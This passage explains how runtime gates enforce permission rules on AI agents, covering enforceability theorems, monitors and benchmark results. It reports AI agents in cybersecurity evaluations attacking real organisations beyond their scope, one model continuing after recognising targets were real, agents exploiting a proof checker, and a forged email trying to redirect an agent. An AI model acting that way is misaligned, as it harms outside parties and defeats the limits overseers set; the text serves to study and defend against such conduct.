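Adding a deadline, as in "every payment is confirmed within 24 hours", also makes the rule a safety property, since nothing can repair a missed deadline. But the gate can't enforce the rule, because it is broken by time passing, which the gate can't stop. Basin and co-authors (2013) distinguished events that a monitor controls from events that it can only observe. A gate can be both sound and transparent only if it controls every step that turns a good prefix into a bad one. Clause (b) meets this condition even though the gate can't stop an administrator from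 revoking access, because the step that breaks the clause is the assistant's next email. "The account never falls below 10,000 euros" does not meet it if the landlord also collects rent by direct debit, which the gate can't stop. The gate could keep a reserve for the rent, but it would then block payments that the rule permits.

Khoury and Hallé also distinguish the power to block an event from the power to insert one. A gate can add a delay but can't remove one that has already happened, and it can block an email that it couldn't write. This distinction matters for deadlines. A gate could meet the 24-hour limit if it could issue the confirmation itself, but not if the confirmation has to come from the supplier.

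### The exact boundary for a gate

Ray's main theorem on enforcement describes which rules a gate can enforce when the actions it allows are irreversible. The gate in the theorem is deterministic, so it always makes the same decision in the same situation. Its memory consists of a finite set of internal states, some registers that each store a value, such as an account name, and counters, which can include a separate one for every payee. The theorem considers any rule that at least one trace satisfies. A gate can enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if

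1. the rule is a safety property, and
2. a machine with the same kind of memory, using the same tests, can tell whether a prefix is still good.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the machine from condition 2 alongside the agent and blocks any action that would turn the trace into a bad prefix. Every prefix of the permitted trace is therefore good, which for a safety property is enough to obey the rule. If the agent's proposed actions already obey the rule, they never form a bad prefix, so the gate never blocks them.

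For the other direction, suppose a sound and transparent gate exists for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless trace *x* breaks the rule without having a bad prefix, so every prefix of *x* also begins a permitted trace. If an agent proposes the actions of *x* one by one, transparency requires the gate to allow each action when it occurs in a permitted trace with the same history. The gate has the same information in both traces, so it must allow the action in *x* too. It therefore allows all of *x*, which breaks the rule, so the gate is not sound. Condition 2 follows with the gate as the machine, because a prefix is good exactly when the gate allows every action in it.

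The published proof has a gap in its last step. Ray defines a sound gate as one that never lets a bad prefix through, but then relies on *x* having a bad prefix, which it doesn't. Under that definition, a gate that allowed everything would count as sound for the confirmation rule. The argument works if soundness requires every endless trace that the gate lets through to obey the rule, as Khoury and Hallé define it.

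Ray extends the result in three ways. A gate that can run any program with unrestricted memory can still enforce only safety properties, and only those for which some procedure can decide whether a prefix is good. Letting the gate decide partly at random doesn't allow it to enforce anything other than safety properties. Letting it rewrite actions as well as block them doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules, although a good rewrite may cost the firm less than a block.

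The theorem holds "relative to" a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, which Ray assumes the gate receives and can trust. If the list includes "the goods have arrived", the gate can easily enforce clause (c) by blocking every payment for which the answer is no. But the theorem doesn't show how to find out whether the goods have arrived. Ray gives a separate statistical treatment of facts that only a fallible judge can estimate.

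The theorem also treats a blocked action as if nothing had happened. In practice, the agent may notice the block and try something else. The theorem still guarantees that later attempts won't break the rule, but not that the agent will finish its task.

### Clauses (a) and (b) on a short trace

To enforce clause (a), the gate keeps one counter for each combination of payee and day. For clause (b), it needs only one yes-or-no entry recording whether access has been revoked. The table shows how both clauses apply over eight events.

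| Event | Test | Decision | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday: pay Alder 1,200 | 0 + 1,200 ≤ 2,000 | Allow | Alder, Monday: 1,200 |
| 2. Monday: pay Birch 1,900 | 0 + 1,900 ≤ 2,000 | Allow | Birch, Monday: 1,900 |
| 3. Monday: pay Alder 900 | 1,200 + 900 > 2,000 | Block | No change |
| 4. Monday: pay Alder 800 | 1,200 + 800 ≤ 2,000 | Allow | Alder, Monday: 2,000 |
| 5. Tuesday: pay Alder 900 | 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 | Allow | Alder, Tuesday: 900 |
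| 6. Tuesday: an administrator revokes access | None | Observe only | Access: revoked |
| 7. Tuesday: email Birch | Access revoked? Yes | Block | No change |
| 8. Tuesday: pay Birch 300 | 0 + 300 ≤ 2,000 | Allow | Birch, Tuesday: 300 |

The first payment on Tuesday starts a new counter rather than resetting the old one, so the gate needs a clock that the agent can't change. Neither clause needs a register. A rule that only the person who logged in may open a record would need one, because the gate would have to store the name given at login and compare it with later requests.

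In event 8, the gate lets money leave after somebody has revoked the assistant's access, because clause (b) covers only sending. The gate applied the clause as written, so the firm should rewrite the clause.

The table also assumes that the gate finishes with one action before it considers the next. Suppose that after event 3 the assistant proposes two payments of 800 euros to Alder at once, and the gate checks both before updating the counter. Both checks pass, because 1,200 + 800 ≤ 2,000, and Alder receives 2,800 euros on Monday. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a permission language and gate whose proofs assume one call at a time for this kind of reason. Its gate also counts an action against the limit before the action runs, and doesn't restore the allowance if the action fails. Under clause (a), a payment that the bank rejects would therefore still use up part of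 the day's 2,000 euros. Restoring the allowance would be riskier, since the gate may not know whether a payment that timed out went through.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules are not sets of permitted traces. Suppose the firm may be up for sale, and the assistant must reveal nothing to outsiders about whether it is. A journalist asks for a meeting on Friday. The table compares how two possible assistants would reply.

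| | If a sale is planned | If no sale is planned |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | "Friday is full." | "Friday is full." |
| Second assistant | "Friday is full." | "Come at ten." |

The first assistant reveals nothing because its reply is the same whether or not a sale is planned, while the second reveals the sale to anyone who knows how it behaves. Yet when a sale is planned, the two assistants produce identical traces. A set of permitted traces must either include or exclude that trace, so it can't permit the first assistant's behaviour and forbid the second's. To enforce the rule, the gate would need the reply the assistant would have given if the secret had been different, which even a complete record of the run, including the secret, doesn't contain. Khoury and Hallé note that monitors can't generally enforce rules of this kind, which computer scientists call noninterference policies.

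A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule about single traces, such as "send nothing outside the firm after opening the file on the sale". Agenra does this by labelling each value the agent handles with a sensitivity level. A value made from several others takes the highest level among them, so adding public text to a confidential report leaves the result confidential. Only a step the firm has declared a cleaning step, such as one that keeps only the approved fields, can lower the level. Such rules also stop harmless messages, and the gate relies on the firm being right that the cleaning step removes the secret.

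### Whether a rule can ever fire

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found vacuous rules, which never apply, by checking every possible request. That method can't be used for rules about traces, because a trace can be any length. Ray proves that for some rule languages, no method works in every case.

The proof uses a language with two counters that rules can increase, decrease and compare with zero, which is enough to imitate any computer program. For any program, one can write a rule that carries out one step of the program each time the agent acts, and that counts as broken when the program stops. This rule can block an action if and only if the program eventually stops. A general method for finding vacuous rules, which never block anything, would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the gate only has to carry out one step per action.

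Ray also describes a restricted language in which a program can always find the answer. Its main restrictions are:

- Counters only go up.
- Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount now proposed, with a fixed number.
- A rule about individual payees looks only at the counters of the payee in question.
- Separate parts of the rule set don't refer to each other's memory.

Clauses (a) and (b) both fit the restrictions, which reduce an unlimited number of situations to a finite number. For clause (a), a counter that has passed 2,000 never comes back down, so the analysis can treat all higher values as one. In whole euros, this leaves 2,002 values: 0 to 2,000, and "over". It is also enough to analyse one payee, because if any payee can receive too much, the payments to that payee alone break the limit. The problem is then in the class PSPACE, so the memory needed grows at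 most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the running time may grow much faster.

It is easy to write a rule outside this language without noticing. "Never refund a customer more than the customer has paid" compares two counters that only go up. Ray points out that rules which may compare counters in this way can simulate counters that go down, so the guarantee no longer holds. A firm can still write such a rule and the gate can still enforce it, but the firm may have to look for vacuous rules by testing. Ray's proofs are written by hand, and the accompanying program checks the simplifications only for limits of up to three and traces of up to five actions.

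### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

A change to the rules can also stop an agent from doing its job, even if the gate enforces every rule correctly. Firms expect this when they tighten a permission, but it can also happen when they widen one. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete two files, A and B, once each. The gate checks a list of permissions in order and uses up the first one that fits. The list initially contains one deletion of B, followed by one deletion of A. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, the gate uses up the widened permission, and the remaining permission doesn't cover B.

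| The agent deletes | Before: "B once", then "A once" | After: "A or B once", then "A once" |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then B | Both allowed | B blocked |
| A, then A again | Second deletion blocked | Both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the wider permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, which is legitimate, but it can delete A twice, which is forbidden. Putting the narrower permission first would fix the first problem but not the second. Testing can miss both problems, because an agent that happens to delete B first will succeed.

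Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check separately whether a revised policy still excludes what it should and whether every sequence of calls that worked before still works. For the second check, they look for a way to match the old permissions with the new ones so that the new list allows any call the old list would have allowed, however many calls came before. Raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list always passes this check. For less obvious changes, a proof checker tests a proposed matching.

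They tried the method on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that kept every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one, and replaying the lost workflows confirmed that they no longer ran. The test shows that the method sorts such cases correctly, but not how often real revisions break something. The method also can't replace the first check. In an application that sends a report, raising the limit on sending kept every old workflow but also let the agent send the report twice.

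### Two working gates

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which puts much of this theory into practice. ContrAgent turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that reads one action at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose a rule allows refunds only after approval and only up to 42 dollars. If the agent has approval and proposes a refund of 50 dollars, the automaton reaches a state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied, so ContrAgent blocks the refund and gives the agent the reason.

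ContrAgent handles "send a confirmation after each refund" differently, because the agent can still comply at any point before the session ends. After a refund, the rule stays pending until the agent sends the confirmation. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any missing confirmations and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send them. If the rule instead requires the confirmation to be the agent's very next action, ContrAgent can reject any other action the agent proposes until it sends the confirmation.

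Xiao and colleagues tested the gate on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The procedure permitted the customer's request in some tasks and forbade it in others.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
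| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the agent's instructions, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks under every set-up. Even with the stronger model, the share of permitted tasks completed in healthcare fell from 90% to 83%, because the agent didn't try again after receiving an explanation of the block.

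SOPBench suits this kind of gate well. Its procedures are already written as structured lists of conditions, and the tool calls show nearly everything those conditions depend on, such as whether the agent used a tool and whether the tool succeeded. Xiao and colleagues replayed their rules over 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the procedures, and caught only about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential fact the gate relied on would have raised that figure by 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the rest of the shortfall to violations their rules didn't cover.

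*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar gate to "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities. In one example, an agent processing video from a car must validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it to pick out moving objects. The agent skips the validation, although each of its calls looks correct on its own. VIGIL detects the violation by searching the trace for an earlier validation of the same estimate. It decides prohibitions and preconditions like this one before the call runs, but waits until the run ends to decide duties that a later step could still fulfil. Li and colleagues call all their rules safety properties, but duties with no deadline don't fit the standard definition.

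In a test on 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. Two earlier systems that judge each call as the agent proposes it, AgentSpec and Progent, caught 34 and 40. A language model that read the whole trace caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. Because the runs were recordings, the figures measure how well VIGIL detects violations, not what agents would have done after a block.

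Li and colleagues trace VIGIL's errors to two sources. Some false alarms came from mistakes in translating skills into rules. One skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model that drafted the rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. The misses came from actions that never appeared in the trace. One skill required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file, but a single script did both, so the trace showed only one call. To enforce that rule, the firm would have to stop scripts from deleting files directly and make every deletion a separate call that passes through the gate.

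## Permissions when a relevant fact is hidden at the time of the decision

Until the firm buys a delivery scanner, its gate can't apply clause (c) exactly as written. If a short delay does no harm, the gate can still prevent the worst outcome, paying for goods that didn't come, by holding each payment until somebody has looked at the loading dock.

### Responses that are safe in every possible world

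*AI Harness* gives a general condition for when this kind of caution works. Take everything the gate can see, including the action the agent has just proposed, and group together all the worlds that would look the same. For each world *w* in a group *G*, let *S*(*w*) be the set of responses that the gate can make in that world and that keep the firm in an acceptable situation, whatever happens next. A gate that reacts only to what it currently sees can stay safe if and only if

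⋂ *S*(*w*) ≠ ∅ for every group *G*, where the intersection runs over all *w* in *G*.

Every group needs at least one response that is safe in all of its worlds. The gate makes one choice per group, so if the gate is always safe, that choice must be safe in every world of the group. If every group has such a response, the designer can pick one for each group and use those choices as the gate's rule. Each response leads to another acceptable situation, where the rule applies again.

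The same-signal test is stricter because it requires all the worlds in a group to have the same ideal verdict, and clause (c) fails it. But if a delay is harmless, paying is safe when the goods arrived, and holding is safe whether or not they did. The gate can therefore stay safe by holding, though this is often not the ideal response.

Holding the payment isn't always safe, however. Suppose the supplier can cancel all future orders after one late payment, and the firm can't do without those orders. Then the only safe response is to pay if the goods arrived and to hold if they didn't. Since the agent can't tell whether they arrived, no rule it can follow is safe in both cases, and the firm has to get more information or change the contract.

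The same-signal test compares worlds two at a time, but checking pairs is not enough for the common-safe-action criterion. Suppose Alder has three bank accounts, and the bank warns that a fraudster controls one of them but doesn't know which. The payment has to be made today. Whichever account the fraudster controls, the other two are safe. Any two of these three possible worlds therefore have a safe account in common, but no account is safe in all three.

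Like the same-signal test, this criterion is reliable only if the designer's list includes every world that can occur. Adding worlds that can't occur does less harm. Alglave and Cousot show that a guard then stays sound, although it may block some acceptable actions.

The agent's proposal can shorten the list. Suppose the assistant proposes "pay the balance" only on orders with a deposit, and "pay in full" only on the others. A gate with no record of deposits could then infer from the proposal whether the firm had paid one. *AI Harness* proves that seeing the proposal never makes it harder to find a safe response and sometimes makes it possible to find one. But the inference fails if the firm is wrong about when the agent makes each proposal, for example because a forged email can persuade the assistant to propose full payment on an order with a deposit.

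### A payment that times out

A hidden fact can also be the outcome of the agent's own last action. The assistant tells the bank to pay Alder 800 euros, and the connection drops before the bank replies. Either the payment failed, or it went through and only the reply was lost.

| Response | If the payment failed | If the payment went through |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Alder gets 800 euros | Alder gets 1,600 euros |
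| Record the invoice as paid | Alder gets nothing | Alder gets 800 euros |
| Hold | Alder is still waiting | Alder has 800 euros, but the invoice stays open |
| Ask the bank for the payment's status | The gate learns that it should retry | The gate learns that it should stop |
| Retry with the same payment key | Alder gets 800 euros | The bank recognises the repeat and pays nothing more |

Retrying a payment is right if the first attempt failed, but pays twice if it succeeded. A status query is safe in both cases, and its answer shows which one applies, so the gate can then select the right response. A payment key, a unique reference attached to a payment, lets the bank recognise a repeated request. This makes a retry safe in both cases, even if nobody ever finds out what happened the first time.

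If the bank answers "no such payment" while the first payment is still in a queue, both worlds remain possible after the query. A retry with the payment key is safe only if the first attempt carried the same key and the bank still has it on record. The gate must also treat the retry as the same payment under clause (a). If it counted each attempt separately, a payment of 1,200 euros and its retry would total 2,400 euros, and the gate would block a harmless request.

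*SafeCommit* (2026) builds this kind of query into a general procedure for agents that act on what they remember. The software releases a proposed action only if the action is safe in every world that is still plausible. Otherwise, it looks for a query that uses few resources and has few side effects, updates the list of plausible worlds and checks again. To keep the list short, it merges worlds in which the same actions are safe. For the timed-out payment, the same actions are safe whether the connection failed at the bank's end or the firm's, so the list needs only one entry for both.

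### Staying safe and making progress

A gate that holds every payment never pays for missing goods, but suppliers would stop dealing with a firm that never pays them. *AI Harness* therefore separates the guarantee that a gate can stay safe indefinitely from the stronger guarantee that it can also reach a verified goal within a fixed number of steps, whatever happens.

To find where progress is guaranteed, one works backwards from the goal:

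1. List the situations in which the gate already has confirmation that the goal is met.
2. Add every situation in which some safe response always leads to a situation already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing to add.

A situation that joins the list in round n needs n steps in the worst case. For the payment to Alder, "paid and confirmed" is on the list from the start. If a retry is certain to work and the bank confirms it, "known to have failed" joins in the first round. "Timed out" joins in the second, because a status query leads to either "paid and confirmed" or "known to have failed". Without a status query or a payment key, "timed out" never joins the list, although the gate can safely hold in that situation forever.

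The exact method is practical only for small problems. The true world is hidden from the gate, so the method has to work with every *set* of worlds that might remain possible. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 worlds and up to 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 such sets.

*AI Harness* also reports an experiment that removes one of the gate's resources at a time. Language models from three families (DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4) proposed updates to records in 30 tasks, each needing two, four or six updates. Two servers could carry out an update, but only one was correct at any moment. The gate could send the update to either server or hold it. Using the wrong server or making the same update twice counted as a violation. Sometimes a server acknowledged an update without making it, in which case a second attempt was certain to work.

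In the full set-up, the gate had telemetry that identified the correct server, authority to use both servers, and the ability to verify an update's effect by reading the record afterwards. Each of the other set-ups lacked one of these. Every set-up had 450 runs and received the same proposals from the models. The table covers 428 runs per set-up, excluding the 22 in which the model's proposal didn't fit the task.

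| Set-up | Violations | Tasks completed | Completions the gate could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| No telemetry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority to use only one server | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| No verification of effects | 0 | 410 | None |

All four gates were safe, but only the full set-up guaranteed progress. Without telemetry, each server was unsafe in one of the two possible worlds, so holding was the only response safe in both. In a separate check, a gate that had to choose a server was wrong half the time. Without verification, the gate couldn't safely retry, because the update might already have gone through. Most tasks were complete at the end, but the gate could not identify which ones.

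The zero in the second row follows from the design, because a fixed rule made the gate without telemetry hold at its first decision, which ended the run. The experiment therefore confirms that the software behaves as the theory predicts, but it does not measure how often a working agent would stall.

Some of the counts also seem inconsistent. In the tasks with two updates, the full set-up recorded 14 updates that a server had acknowledged but not made, so at least seven runs must have been affected. In the set-up without verification, the gate never retried, so all of those runs should have ended incomplete, but the results show only six incomplete runs. The longer tasks have the same mismatch. Unless the servers failed at different points in the two set-ups, which the description of the experiment makes unlikely, one of the counts is wrong. This doesn't affect the argument about which guarantees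 are possible, because that argument rests on the worked cases rather than the rates.

### Weighing the probabilities

When no response is safe in every world, *AI Harness* suggests choosing, for each group, the response that is least likely to be unsafe. Choosing at random can't reduce the chance of an unsafe response any further. But this rule treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so for an invoice the firm also needs to know what each mistake would cost.

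Suppose an invoice is for 1,000 euros and there is a 95% chance that the goods arrived. If the gate pays and they didn't, the firm loses the 1,000 euros. If the gate holds the payment and they did, the delay costs 20 euros. The expected losses are:

- paying: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 euros
- holding: 0.95 × 20 = 19 euros

Holding is better, even though the goods have probably arrived. If *p* is the probability of delivery, paying becomes better when

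(1 − *p*) × 1,000 < 20*p*, or *p* > 1,000/1,020 ≈ 98%.

The threshold depends on how much of the money the firm could get back. If it could recover half of a mistaken payment, paying would be better above about 96%. By the same calculation, a call to the warehouse that settled the question immediately would be worth up to 19 euros, which is the expected loss from holding the payment without calling.

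Expected losses are a reasonable guide when a firm pays thousands of similar invoices and can absorb a few mistakes, but not when a single payment could bankrupt it or when someone else bears the harm. Under clause (d), sending an email without delay might save the firm a few euros, but a customer whose medical details reach a stranger gets none of that saving. If the law forbids the disclosure outright, it is illegal however unlikely it was.

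The probability may also change once the gate uses it. The 95% might come from last year's invoices, nearly all from honest suppliers. If fraudsters learn which invoices the gate pays without checking, they will send more of that kind, and the old figure will no longer apply. The firm should then go back to seeking a response that is safe in every world it can't rule out.

Small risks also add up. *AI Harness* uses the rule that the probability of at least one failure in a series of steps is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for each step. With a 0.1% risk per payment, that sum reaches 100% after 1,000 payments, so the rule no longer gives any assurance. If the failures are independent, the actual probability is about 63%. *AI Harness* adds that the figure for each step needs its own justification and a failure rate from a single experiment isn't enough.

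### Facts hidden from the agent

The agent can also lack a fact that its permission depends on, and its instructions may even contain false information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such cases, which the company disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic had asked its Claude models to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. Across six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

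A target could be part of the exercise or belong to an outsider, and the two could look much alike to the model because practice systems often contain realistic details. The model had permission to attack only if the target was part of the exercise. Stopping to report the problem would have been safe in either case, though it would have left the test unfinished. But the instructions had ruled out the possibility that the target belonged to an outsider, so a model that relied on them had no reason to stop.

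False information doesn't explain all six runs equally well, because the three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the runs. In each of them it eventually recognised that the systems were real, but it carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.
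- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is more convincing for the models that believed the false statement than for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. In a later, wider review, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests from the same supplier and with the same false statement about internet access.

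### Unclear limits and disregarded limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a different problem in the same month, after deliberately giving agents internet access during a cybersecurity exercise so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

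According to OpenAI, the instructions named the practice networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. The rest of the internet was on neither list. AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the practice networks, but it hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still took unauthorised actions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation. AISI couldn't yet establish when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

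*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a clearer limit helps. In this AISI study, agents worked on difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so nobody was harmed. The researchers switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

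The standard instructions listed certain networks, but not the public internet, as in scope. GPT-6 Astra still attempted the most serious type of out-of-scope action in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. The researchers then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with out-of-scope attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

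The size of the fall suggests that most of these attacks depended on the limit being left implicit. In the remaining four runs, Astra crossed a limit that its instructions stated clearly. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and it applies only to scenarios chosen because they provoked this behaviour. Unclear wording did not fully explain the attacks before the change either, since Astra sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope in its own reasoning.

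In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Asking is a sensible response to an unclear limit, but the software always gave the same automatic reply: "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." Because the reply would have been the same whether or not the operator approved, it contained no information about approval. Astra still treated it as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. Anyone who runs agents unattended could avoid this ambiguity by having the software reply that nobody is available and that the request is refused.

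Souly and colleagues think the main limitation of their study is that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. They think this may explain some of the attacks. The attacks would still not have been permissible, because the added sentence applies to both real and simulated targets.

The rule "attack only the listed targets" has an advantage over "attack only simulated targets" when the agent may be unable to tell whether a target is simulated. The list is in the agent's own instructions, and a gate can check the address of each connection against it.

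Such a gate is still necessary, because agents don't always follow rules they can apply. The Decoder, a news site, reports on another AISI study in which cybersecurity tasks came with clear rules. All five models tested tried to get around the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, although these figures include shortcuts and workarounds as well as expressly forbidden actions. After its own incident, AISI began building detailed network controls into its cybersecurity exercises. Such controls can restrict where an agent connects, whether or not it believes the target is real.

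## Records and signatures that make a fact checkable

A gate can compare an address with a list of targets because somebody wrote the list beforehand and the gate can read it. Most of the facts in the office assistant's clauses arise elsewhere, such as on a loading dock or in the manager's head. The gate can use them only through a record, for example a scan, a database entry or a signed message. The rule then depends on the record, so the firm needs a reason to believe the record is accurate.

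*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that act for people who don't trust each other. It separates the record from the record's link to the world, because a program can check whether the record satisfies the contract but can't check by itself whether the record is true.

### A travel contract with a proof for every call

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which the agency built and runs. Three constraints must hold at every moment:

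- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- The agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A language model that both sides chose in advance gives the ratings. A program called the Airlock runs the agent in a sandbox, where it can act on the outside world only through the contract's tools. The Airlock also holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. If the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

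The agent can plan the trip in any way, but it has to attach a formal proof, written in Lean, that each tool call satisfies the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is valid.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that isn't very honest. It first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the first answer stays on record. It then books Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later, it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and it tries to. The Airlock doesn't detect that the email is a trick, but it blocks this call too because the agent can't prove that the address is approved.

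A simpler gate could keep the trip within budget by capping each night at 600 euros, but it would also reject a trip with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which costs 1,900 euros in total. With proofs, the family only has to state the overall limit, and the agent has to show that each booking keeps the trip within it.

### What the proof has to cover

The agent sees only part of the system, and the proof has to allow for the rest. Let *v* be what the agent sees, and let *C*(*s*) mean that the state *s* keeps the contract. Each tool comes with a model of its effects, in which *D*(*s*, *s*′) means that a call starting in *s* could pass through *s*′. The agent has to prove that, for all *s* and *s*′,

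if *s* would look like *v*, and *C*(*s*) and *D*(*s*, *s*′) both hold, then *C*(*s*′) holds.

The proof must therefore cover every state the agent can't rule out and everything the call might do from there, including before it finishes. This resembles the earlier condition that a response must be safe in every world that looks the same to the agent, but here the agent must also prove it.

Suppose the agent could see its bookings but not the fees, which might total anywhere from 0 to 30 euros. It has committed 1,900 euros of a 2,000-euro budget and wants to book a taxi for 90. If it only had to prove that the total stays within budget for its best guess of the fees, say 10 euros, it could book the taxi, but the family could end up paying 2,020 euros. If it had to prove this for every possible fee, it could not book that taxi but could book one for 70 euros, since 1,900 + 70 + 30 = 2,000.

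The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because a statement about every outcome is true when there are no outcomes. Since conditions can change while the Airlock checks a proof, the agent must also show that the call will still be safe after the Airlock takes a stated number of further steps. If checking takes longer than that, the proof expires.

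Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe gate with the same view and models can be more permissive than this requirement, because any such gate must block every call for which the statement is false. The Airlock only checks an argument that the agent has found, whereas the gates in Ray's theorem must decide whether an action is safe. The Airlock's contract can therefore include clauses that no general procedure could decide.

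The disadvantage is that the Airlock blocks a safe call if the agent can't find the proof. In Khoury and Hallé's terms, the Airlock is sound but not transparent. We don't know how often this would happen. Ciliberto and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs of their results but report no trials that measure whether agents find the required proofs in time or finish useful work.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

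Under the main theorem's four assumptions, the contract's constraints hold from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false statement through |
| The tool models include everything that can happen during a call | A booking can add a tax that the model leaves out |
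| The contract starts in a state that satisfies it, and the Airlock's own steps preserve this | The Airlock waits too long and misses the deadline |
| The Airlock runs as specified | It checks a proof about the Aurora, then books the Belvedere |

The last assumption also requires the Airlock to write the statement that the agent must prove. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation. If an agent can redefine the symbols so that the required statement means "true", it can give a valid proof that shows nothing about the call.

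None of the four assumptions requires the agent to be honest, but the second is hard to satisfy without the sandbox. If the agent could also write to the hotel from its own email account, the designers would have to include in their model of every tool whatever the agent might do through that account in the meantime. In the sandbox, they need to model only the tools, the outside services and the passage of time, and they can reuse those models for any agent.

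The family still has to know that the real Airlock is running, not a copy the agency has altered. Remote attestation can establish this. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result, and the family compares the measurement with that of the published version. This shows which software is running, but not whether the software is correct or whether the hotel keeps its promises. Attestation also doesn't keep the trip private if the agent runs on an outside company's language model, because that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model.

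### Fidelity and adequacy

The main theorem concerns the Airlock's record, which could show 1,900 euros of spending when the hotel has actually charged 2,100. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add two conditions that connect the record to the world:

- **Fidelity:** the record is a true description of the world when the contract starts, and remains true whatever the tools and outside services do.
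- **Adequacy:** if a record is true and satisfies the contract, the parties have the protection they wanted.

Whether a record stays true depends on exactly what was recorded. Suppose a booking service confirms a room at noon, the hotel cancels at three, and the agent asks for its fee at four.

| Time | Event | "The service reported a confirmed booking at noon" | "The booking is confirmed" |
|---|---|---|---|
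| 12:00 | The service confirms the room | True | True |
| 15:00 | The hotel cancels | True | False |
| 16:00 | The agent asks for its fee | True | False |

The first claim describes a past event, so nothing that happens later can make it false. The second describes the present, so the hotel can make it false without anyone changing the record. But the first claim isn't adequate if the family wants a room, because it stays true even after they lose the room. The second would be adequate if it could be kept true. In general, fidelity is easier to achieve with a more modest claim, but adequacy is harder.

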